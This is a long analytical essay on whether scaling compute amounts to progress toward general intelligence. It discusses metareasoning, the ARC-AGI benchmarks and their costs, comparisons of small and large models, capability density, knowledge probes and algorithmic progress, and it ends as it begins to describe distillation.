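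Defining intelligence as ability per unit of compute would make the critics right that scaling is not progress toward general intelligence, but only by definition. Only evidence that ability grows as fast as compute could count against their conclusion. The definition would also have to require breadth, or a pocket calculator would count as highly intelligent because it does arithmetic with very little compute.

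Brock has a different objection, that nobody has shown that intelligence is a quantity. An IQ score ranks a person within a group. Someone who scores 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70, because "twice" has no meaning on that scale. Brock is responding to Altman, but the objection applies equally to the ratio. If we can only rank systems by intelligence, we can't divide a system's intelligence by its electricity use. We can still compare the efficiency of two systems with the same abilities by how much electricity each uses.

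### Deciding how hard to think

That leaves the critics' fourth premise, that an intelligent system fits its effort to the difficulty of the task. This premise has serious theory behind it. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked on metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. They treated each computation as an action with benefits and drawbacks, so further thinking is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the harm from delay.

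Russell also developed the idea of bounded optimality. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program for its environment that its hardware allows, even if some of its decisions are imperfect. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea, called resource rationality, to people. A mental shortcut that sometimes causes mistakes may still be the best use of a person's limited time and attention.

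Achille and Soatto give a simple form of the stopping problem. The user's net gain is:

J = R − λT

R is the value of the best answer so far, T is the time or number of tokens used, and λ is the penalty for each unit of T. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each further attempt carries a penalty of 0.01. If the system has no answer yet and an attempt has a 20% chance of success, the expected gain of 0.2 exceeds the penalty, so the system should try again. If the chance is only 0.5%, the expected gain of 0.005 is less than the penalty, so it should give up. It should also stop once it has an answer known to be correct, because another attempt can add nothing.

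This supports the earlier doubt about premise 4, because the right amount of effort depends on the expected benefit of more thinking, not on difficulty itself.

The right amount also depends on λ, which comes from outside the system. A student gets tired and has other things to do, but a model has no such reason to stop unless somebody builds one in. If its training rewarded correct answers and didn't penalize length, twelve unnecessary checks of 2 plus 3 did not lower its reward, and checking would have raised it whenever it caught an occasional slip. The extra checks then waste electricity that somebody has to pay for, but they are better evidence of what the developer rewarded than of how well the model can think. Achille and Soatto say that developers can't settle λ during training, because it depends on the user and the situation.

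Critics can fairly reply that an intelligent system should manage its effort sensibly once someone does tell it how much that effort counts against it. This is harder than it sounds, because the system has to predict whether more thinking will help. The models that Sun and colleagues tested could not do so reliably, and that is a failure at a real skill. The skill would come under metacognition, one of the ten faculties in Burnell and colleagues' framework. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten to fail at some tasks that most people can do.

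However, a system can be weak in one faculty and very strong in others. A mathematician who adds up a restaurant bill 13 times wastes time, but her theorems are still true. The critics' argument works only if the waste shows a general lack of intelligence, and the theory of metareasoning doesn't support that. It treats solving a problem and deciding how long to work on it as separate tasks, and a system can be much better at one than the other.

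Poor judgment about effort becomes a lack of ability when the token budget is fixed. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens for a job with 100 easy steps and one hard step that needs 50,000. If it spends 100 tokens on each easy step, it has 90,000 left for the hard one and can finish. If it spends 901 on each, as QwQ does, it has 9,900 left and fails. A test of long tasks with realistic limits would detect this failure under any of the performance-based definitions, without adding efficiency to the definition of intelligence.

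## What tests on unfamiliar puzzles show

Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn a lot from little experience, and the three ARC-AGI tests are his attempt to measure it. If models only repeat what they have read, even the largest should fail on puzzles unlike anything in their training text.

### Grids with a hidden rule

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, a test from 2019, shows a few colored grids before and after a change, plus one "before" grid on its own. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing "after" grid. In one task, short red lines act as mirrors, and the solver has to draw the reflection of each blue-green shape.

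*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that a puzzle usually has about three example pairs of grids, each grid at most 30 by 30 cells in ten colors, and that the solver gets two attempts. An attempt succeeds only if every cell is right. The puzzles require no language or facts, only ideas that most children have by age four, such as what an object is and how to count a few objects.

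Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help, and three examples are far too few for methods that learn from millions. The official test puzzles are also private. Brute force was harder to prevent, and the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet puts the limit of such programs at about 50%. Language models did much worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% four years later, after a great deal of scaling.

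ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but combined several rules in each puzzle. A later step often depends on the result of an earlier one, which leaves a program few shortcuts. People took about five minutes per puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles, in the sense that at least two testers solved each one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average tester solved 60%.

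Something like memorization eventually returned, because a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts, millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as numbers and didn't mention the test or any colors, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the test's own color code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that models have seen a lot of this material, by accident or by design, but they can't say how much it raises the scores.

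### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the other 110 are private, harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

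To guard against guessing, the designers rejected any level, apart from the easy first ones, that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries. They also checked that the games differed from one another by testing whether a single program could play two of them and still be less than half as long as two separate programs. Ten members of the public then tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it.

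*ARC-AGI-3* gives the score for each level as:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

- h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the testers who finished the level.
- a is the number of actions the AI took.

Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions. An AI that takes 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%. Because the ratio is squared, an AI that tries everything scores poorly. But ARC Prize stops official runs at about five times the human count to save money, so the AI that needed 100 actions would score zero. The limit of 1.15 prevents an unusual shortcut on one level from dominating a game's score.

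Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. If an AI matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the next two, which earns a quarter of the weight for each, and never finishes the last, it scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or about 32%.

The standard has become slightly easier since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original baseline as the second-best of the ten players, with no credit for beating it. No leading model reached 1% in March under either version.

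### What the older puzzles cost

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 became the first language model to do well on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI had trained it on part of the public puzzle set. ARC Prize ran it twice on 100 private puzzles. With six attempts per puzzle, it scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, it scored 87.5%, using 57 million tokens per puzzle at a cost of about $4,560 each. ARC Prize estimated these costs from the price of a later model. People had solved such puzzles for roughly $5 each.

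So 172 times the compute cut the errors by about half, the kind of trade-off Ord criticizes. Chollet still considered the result a breakthrough, arguing that spending more on GPT-4 could not have produced it and that "architecture is everything". The ARC Prize Foundation made a similar argument in March 2026, reporting that the latest models did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 if they answered without reasoning first. This evidence suggests that the larger training runs of 2019 to 2023 did not produce the ability to solve new puzzles, but that more compute improved this ability once developers had found a method that produced it.

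A year after o3, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 a puzzle, 1/390 of the price of o3's expensive run. Vahdati and colleagues warn that the price fell largely because of less parallel sampling. A more informative comparison is with o3's cheaper run, which cost a little more than twice as much as GPT-5.2 Pro and made far more mistakes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 93.0% at $1.88 a puzzle, less than ARC Prize had paid people.

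Prices also varied a lot between models from the same company. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

A high score on the grids was a poor predictor of performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Opus 4.6 had the best result at launch, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

### GPT-6 Astra

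Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize tested it on the 55 private games used for commercial models. ARC Prize used two setups, often called harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a game. The standard setup is the same for every company's models. The model receives the current state of the game and any notes it wrote for itself, but loses the rest of its reasoning after each turn. The provider's setup uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condense the history when it gets long.

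According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup, for $26,098, and 99.9% on the provider's, for $18,817. The table gives the results at every setting of the effort control, with total costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Effort | Score, standard | Score, provider's | Cost, standard | Cost, provider's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
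| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the standard setup, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra scored 34 points higher in the provider's setup with no reasoning effort than in the standard setup at maximum effort.

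The setup matters a great deal, but the title of Constantin's article goes too far. By ARC Prize's description, the provider's setup adds memory but no hints about the games, and a human player remembers the reasoning behind the last move without any help. Memory also helped the older model, Sol, much less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described in July how the same two features affected Sol, and an estimate quoted by the Hacker News commenter intenex puts Sol at around 30% with them. Astra was therefore far ahead of Sol on either setup. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it treats all companies alike and because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it.

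Maximum effort cost less than no effort on both setups, and about half as much on the standard one, which is the opposite of what the complaint about 2 plus 3 would suggest. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) attributes this to the model needing far fewer steps. Every move means reading the game again and writing a reply, so a model that thinks longer and makes fewer mistakes can save money overall. Sun and colleagues found that high effort multiplied the cost of tasks a model could solve anyway, but on hard tasks it may pay for itself.

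Oddly, Astra did better on the standard setup with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Without hidden reasoning, it may have worked through the puzzles in its visible replies, which this setup carries forward.

In the provider's setup, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games, but it didn't. ARC Prize observes that the best models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play it with about as few actions as people.

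The human baseline deserves some caution, though. ARC Prize paid testers a bonus for each game they finished in a 90-minute session and nothing for saving moves, so they had good reason to press keys and see what happened. If each move had reduced the bonus, testers might have been more careful, and the gap might have been smaller.

Even so, Astra learned what to do in an unfamiliar game from fewer tries than people needed, which challenges the critics' claim that models learn much less efficiently than people. The critics can answer that Astra got this ability from vastly more training than any person has had, which the score doesn't include. Outsiders also can't see how many similar games Astra played in training, and Chollet's formula would count any such practice against it.

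Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't name the setups, but its 99.95% for the original GPT-6 matches that model's score in the provider's setup, not the standard one. In the standard setup, where models have to rely on their own notes, scores are lower and GPT-6.2 trails Claude Fable 5.2. Zvi, quoting ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% there, and in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Claude Fable 5.2 79%.

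### The price of a human player

ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Testers attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $12.78 before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, roughly 27 times as much.

That ratio makes people look slightly cheaper than they were, because they often failed and Astra rarely did. If half of the human attempts succeeded, a finished game would cost about $31 in human pay, and Astra would be about 11 times as expensive.

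Most of a tester's fee pays for time and willingness to take part, so ARC Prize also estimated the electricity a brain would need. A brain runs on about 20 watts and uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a session. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game. Astra's price per game is about half a million times higher.

But that compares a retail price with the cost of energy alone. OpenAI's price also has to cover chips, buildings, staff and research. Even if electricity made up only a hundredth of the price, the model would still use about 5,000 times as much energy per game as a brain.

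Astra thus uses few moves but a lot of computation. Which of these matters for general intelligence depends on the definition, and ARC Prize is not quite consistent about it. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources" and plots every score against its cost, but the score itself does not account for computation.

For judging whether scaled models can learn something new from a handful of tries, the action count is better evidence than the cost. The cost matters in deciding whether to use them for such work, but it may fall, as it did on ARC-AGI-1, where the price dropped below human pay within 14 months of o3.

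### Larger and smaller models

If scale helps with unfamiliar problems, a company's larger models should do better on them than its smaller ones. Anthropic released new versions of its small model (Haiku), its medium one (Sonnet) and a larger one (Opus) within about two weeks in September and October 2026. Thinking Machines, another American AI company, released Inkling 2 Small and the even smaller Inkling 2 Mini in November.

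| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5% | 93.3% | none listed |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 84.5% | 49.3% | none listed |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

The larger model scores higher in every comparison between models from the same company, and the gap widens as the puzzles get harder. Haiku is less than ten points behind Opus on ARC-AGI-1 but 32 points behind on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Haiku scores almost nothing, while Sonnet reaches most of Opus's score.

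This comparison is limited evidence about the effect of size. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so nobody outside the company can say how much larger Sonnet is than Haiku. The models may also have differed in training data, amount of reinforcement learning, and time spent reasoning. The scoring on ARC-AGI-3 exaggerates gaps, because an AI that takes three times as many actions as people gets only 11% of the credit.

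Inkling 2 Small's results suggest that size doesn't explain everything. It matches Sonnet on ARC-AGI-1 and nearly matches it on ARC-AGI-2, but scores 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where Sonnet scores 72.44%. Either the games require something that practice with grids doesn't supply, or the two models played with different setups. GPT-6.1 Sol, from a line of models that OpenAI had been selling at well under half of Astra's price per token, scored 96.37% on ARC-AGI-3 less than four weeks after Astra scored 99.95%. Larger models may reach high scores first even if the task doesn't require their size.

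### Networks built for the puzzles

The 2025 ARC Prize contest produced some much smaller systems. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, less than a four-thousandth as many as QwQ. It starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer and a scratch area of numbers. It updates the scratch area several times, uses the result to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. This repetition gets more out of a small network. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

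CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no training before it is given a puzzle. For each puzzle, it starts with random parameters and adjusts them until the network gives the shortest description it can find of the example grids. The idea is that a short description has to capture the rule, and a network that has captured the rule can fill in the missing grid. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on one gaming graphics card. ARC Prize (2025) reports that CompressARC scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, and between 20% and 34% across different puzzle sets.

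These networks are good evidence that solving some unfamiliar puzzles doesn't require a huge model or a large collection of human text. CompressARC is rather impressive by Chollet's definition because it learns only from the puzzle it is solving, although its designers did build assumptions about grids into the network. But it can only solve these puzzles. A person had to invent a new network for one kind of task, an approach that *The Bitter Lesson* predicts will lose in the long run.

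So far, small specialized systems have been less accurate than large general models. The contest's highest score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24%, from an Nvidia team whose system was built around a model with 4 billion parameters and cost 20 cents a puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues note that the winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach that level. At about the same time, Claude Opus 4.5, which was not specialized for grid puzzles, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026.

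Small models are still competitive on cost. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a small open-source language model that plays the games by writing and running Python programs.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it general intelligence

ARC Prize describes Astra as a step change in what AI can do and meaningful progress toward generalization. But when it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated this in September. The games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite way to win. Much of life is unpredictable and has no definite way to win. Marcus agreed that the score was impressive but did not prove general intelligence.

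Some people saw this as moving the goalposts. In the same discussion, intenex argued that near-perfect results on the best-known test of progress toward general intelligence, which its makers had repeatedly made harder, amounted to general intelligence. ARC Prize has a reasonable defense, because Chollet had written in 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that people can still create such tasks, at least with pictures. But nobody can ever be sure the criterion has been met, since the next designer might think of a new task. ARC Prize is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

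Pixel Magazine, citing The Decoder, reported that Astra had led Chollet to bring forward his forecast for general intelligence, but it gave no new date. A commenter in a thread started by intenex reproduces Chollet's own statement, which is about the ARC-AGI-3 test. When the test came out, people asked him how long a leading model would take to saturate it, and he said about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted it. It took six months, "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He added that the speed of progress would surprise many people and challenge opinions they had formed from older models.

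According to another commenter, Chollet predicted in February that scores would rise fast if the big companies trained for this test as they had for ARC-AGI-2. If OpenAI did so, Astra's early result partly reflects training for one kind of game, and it is weaker evidence of how soon models will handle problems that nobody has prepared them for.

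## Whether small models can replace large ones

The complaint about huge models would be much stronger if small models could do the same work, because most of the extra parameters would then be wasted on hard questions as well as easy ones. Small models can now do much of what only the largest could do two years ago, including answering many everyday questions. It is less clear whether they could have improved this much without the large ones.

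### Small models that beat bigger ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that model size matters less than it did. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects to laws that judge a model's risk by the compute used to train it, partly because smaller models often do better than bigger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker's later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* repeats these comparisons and concludes that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast.

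To show that these weren't isolated cases, Hooker plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. More and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion. Hooker gives two main reasons. Developers now remove duplicates and low-quality text from the training data, so a model needs fewer parameters to learn the same things. They have also found techniques that improve performance a lot with little extra training compute, such as training a model to follow instructions.

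The plot compares the best small model with whatever large models people submitted, including bad ones. It shows that size doesn't guarantee quality, as Chinchilla's better results than the larger Gopher had already shown. Testing whether size still helps requires comparing models of the same age built by the same methods. The larger models usually do better in those comparisons, as they did among Anthropic's and Thinking Machines' models on the ARC tests.

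Llama-3 8B has few parameters, but training it took a lot of computation. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, compared with 20 per parameter for Chinchilla. By the 6ND rule, that took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than Chinchilla needed with nearly nine times as many parameters. Llama-3 8B is inexpensive to run, but it's a poor example of progress without scale because Meta scaled up the training text instead of the parameters.

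### Ability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, turned comparisons like Hooker's into a measurement. They define a model's capability density as:

ρ = N_eff / N

- N is the number of parameters the model has.
- N_eff, the effective size, is the number that a model from a standard reference series would need to get the same score.

A model with 4 billion parameters that scores like a 12-billion-parameter reference model therefore has a density of 3.

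Estimating a model's effective size takes two steps because most of the reference models are too small to do better than guessing on the tests. Xiao and colleagues trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to their loss on the correct answers. They then used stronger, finished models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score. They can reverse the two curves to convert any model's score into a loss, and that loss into an effective number of parameters.

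They applied this to 29 open-weight models and five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law*, the later journal version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is nearly 11-fold a year. In one example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B with 35% of its parameters, four months after Mistral's release. (The team behind the law also develops the MiniCPM models.)

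Part of this growth comes from training on more text, which is also a form of scaling. The calculation assumes that the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, however many the tested model was trained on, so more text raises a model's density. Llama-1, with a density below 0.1, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase in density largely to more and better text, and concede that some developers tune their models to the standard tests, which would also inflate it.

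The law describes how soon a smaller model can match a given level of ability. It doesn't imply that small models are catching up with the best large ones, which also keep improving. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, was among the best open-weight models of its time but not the densest.

### The price of a fixed score

Users care less about parameters than about what an answer costs. In Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score at different dates over about three years. They did this for various scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. On average, the price of a given score fell 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year (0.53^4), a roughly 13-fold drop.

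The article's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. On January 31, 2025, reaching that score cost about $0.30 a question with a new OpenAI reasoning model. (The article calls it o3, but the model OpenAI released that day was o3-mini.) Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in price.

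That is about 80-fold a year, far above the average, because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye find that prices initially fall by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but after two years fall by only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The rate also varies by subject, with games the slowest at 7- to 10-fold a year and mathematics the fastest at 16- to 19-fold.

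A lower price doesn't necessarily mean a smaller model. Xiao and colleagues found that the price of performance at GPT-3.5's level fell from $20 to 7.5 cents per million tokens between December 2022 and August 2024. The price fell faster than density grew, partly because engineers had found better ways to run models of any size. In a comment on Epoch AI's article, Nils H. Lehr suggested that investors may also be subsidizing users, since AI companies have been making large losses. Prices alone can't show how much of the fall comes from subsidies, but it's hard to believe that they account for most of a drop this large.

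A small model that matches an old score may still do worse than the best current model. On *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, GPT-6 Luna was far less reliable than GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Facts that do not compress

Most of the tests behind these findings measure skill at least as much as memory. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) set out to test memory alone. Reasoning cannot supply the exact year a university opened, so a model has to store it. If the year is known to fall within the past 500, storing it takes about 9 bits, because 2^9 is 512. Earlier experiments suggest that a network can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold at most 2 gigabytes of facts, and it needs some of that space for language and reasoning.

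The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest ask for things like the capital of Portugal. Harder ones ask when a little-known institution opened, or what field a particular computer scientist works in, with a paper, system or colleague as evidence. Each question's tier depends on which of six models of increasing size could answer it. For example, a question belongs in the fourth tier if the fourth model could answer it and the third could not. The last tier holds the questions that none of the six models could answer.

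Li ran the test on 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Some of that correlation comes from the test's design, because Li dropped questions that a smaller model on the ladder answered correctly and a larger one got wrong.

The more interesting result concerns time. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored only 0.13 points higher per month than older ones of the same size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If density had doubled every 3.5 months for this kind of knowledge, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. Li made the same calculation for four standard tests, using developers' published scores for 10 to 30 models each:

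| Test | Mainly tests | Monthly gain at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 0.03 points |

SimpleQA matters here because Li didn't design it, and it shows the same flat trend.

Li goes too far in calling this a falsification of the densing law. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critical replication, confirms that recall at a given model size has not improved, and the result held in every check it tried. But it also notes that nobody intended the law to cover obscure facts, and Li accepts that the law holds for skills such as reasoning and following instructions. The sensible conclusion is that developers have learned to fit more skill into each parameter but not more facts.

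Even for skills, the law can't hold for long at a given level of ability. With a doubling every 3.5 months, a model with 56 million parameters would match a 70-billion-parameter model after three years. Li notes that models with 135 million and 270 million parameters still score close to random on the standard tests.

In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number active for each token, accounting for 67% of the variation compared with 41%. These models can therefore gain knowledge from extra parameters without much more computation per token.

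### The dispute over the size estimates

Li's paper became famous for estimating the sizes of models whose developers keep them secret. If recall depends on size, a model's score should indicate how many parameters it has. The paper's first version estimated 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, and the number spread widely online.

*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* found two serious problems. The scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but the code, contrary to the original paper, raised any negative score for a tier to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess a lot. It lifted the smallest from about −0.39 to 0.05, which flattened the line relating score to size, so each extra point for a closed model translated into many more parameters. The critics also flagged about 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, such as one about a Cape Simpson in Greenland, since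 Alaska and Antarctica also have capes by that name. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The critics took the large change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to such choices, and didn't offer the new figure as the true size.

Li then removed the penalty and 89 ambiguous questions. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. A range that wide does little more than place a model in a broad size class. The estimates also fall when a model declines to answer. The estimate for Claude Opus without extended reasoning fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not a smaller network.

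The trend over time is much better supported than any of these size estimates, because it depends only on open-weight models with known parameter counts and held under both ways of scoring.

### Looking things up and thinking longer

A small model can look up facts like when an obscure university opened, so nobody needs a model to remember them. Li cites earlier research in which retrieving documents worked for little-known facts that models failed to recall.

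But the model has to detect when it lacks a fact. On Li's questions about years, models gave a wrong answer up to 37% to 47% of the time, because any plausible year can serve as a guess. A developer could make the model search every time, but then it has more text to process. By the 2NT rule, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 80 trillion operations to process 5,000 tokens of search results. A mixture-of-experts model that stores the fact and uses 50 billion parameters per token needs about 5 trillion to process a question and answer of 50 tokens. The small model does 16 times as much calculation, although the large one needs far more memory chips to hold its parameters.

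Memory is also useful when it isn't clear what to search for. A doctor who suspects a rare disease from two odd symptoms must have heard of the disease. Similarly, a proof may depend on an obscure theorem that is difficult to search for without some idea that it exists. Li's test doesn't measure this advantage, since every question names the thing it asks about.

A better memory counts as more intelligence under definitions based on performance, but not under Chollet's, which excludes stored facts.

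A small model can only partly make up for its size by reasoning longer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* groups models by the compute used to train them and compares their scores at different token budgets. The groups with more training compute scored higher at every budget, though they may also have used better methods, so compute may not explain the whole difference. Li found that reasoning raised scores on obscure facts by only 2.3 points on average and made no difference in the hardest tier.

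### Methods that work better at large scale

Hooker treats better methods as an alternative to more compute. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that the most important methods worked best with a lot of compute. The paper measures a method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. An earlier study estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

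To find out where this came from, they took a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of the changes had saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements since the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. The total stayed under 100-fold even when they added other researchers' estimates for changes they hadn't tested, such as cleaner data.

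They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the target became harder, from about 8-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the curves to a training run typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, gives these gains:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7-fold from balancing parameters and text as Chinchilla did
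- 2.6-fold from everything else they included

Together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. Because they multiply, Gundlach and colleagues use logarithms to calculate each change's share, and the two that depend on scale account for 88%. A developer working with 10^16 operations might have gained only 20-fold from the same decade of research, less than from better chips.

This is a long extrapolation. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and training one that size at Chinchilla's ratio takes about 10^17 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 figure. They also ran no experiments on data quality and left out reinforcement learning, both of which matter a great deal to recent small models.

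"Scale" in this result means training compute, not the number of parameters. Llama-3 8B took over 50 times as much compute to train as the 2023 example, so it could benefit fully from methods that work best at scale. The finding is bad news for people with small computing budgets, but much less so for rich companies building small models.

A software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms while the supply of chips stays almost fixed, is less likely if new methods need growing compute to be useful. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that this effect is probably small, because companies likely compare new methods with fairly recent ones.

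Davidson illustrates the point with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold, which is still most of the apparent gain.

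The two arguments are compatible. Compute grew about ten-million-fold over the decade Gundlach and colleagues studied, so scale could inflate a gain much more than in Davidson's example, where compute grew threefold. But Davidson's numbers can't show how large the effect is in practice, and he asks companies to publish the measurements that would.

### How large models train small ones

Many small models owe some of their ability directly to larger ones, through distillation. In the simplest version, a developer:

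1. trains a large model, the teacher;
2. gives it many prompts and saves its answers;
3. removes bad answers, for example by running the programs it wrote;
4. trains a smaller model, the student, to predict the saved answers token by token.
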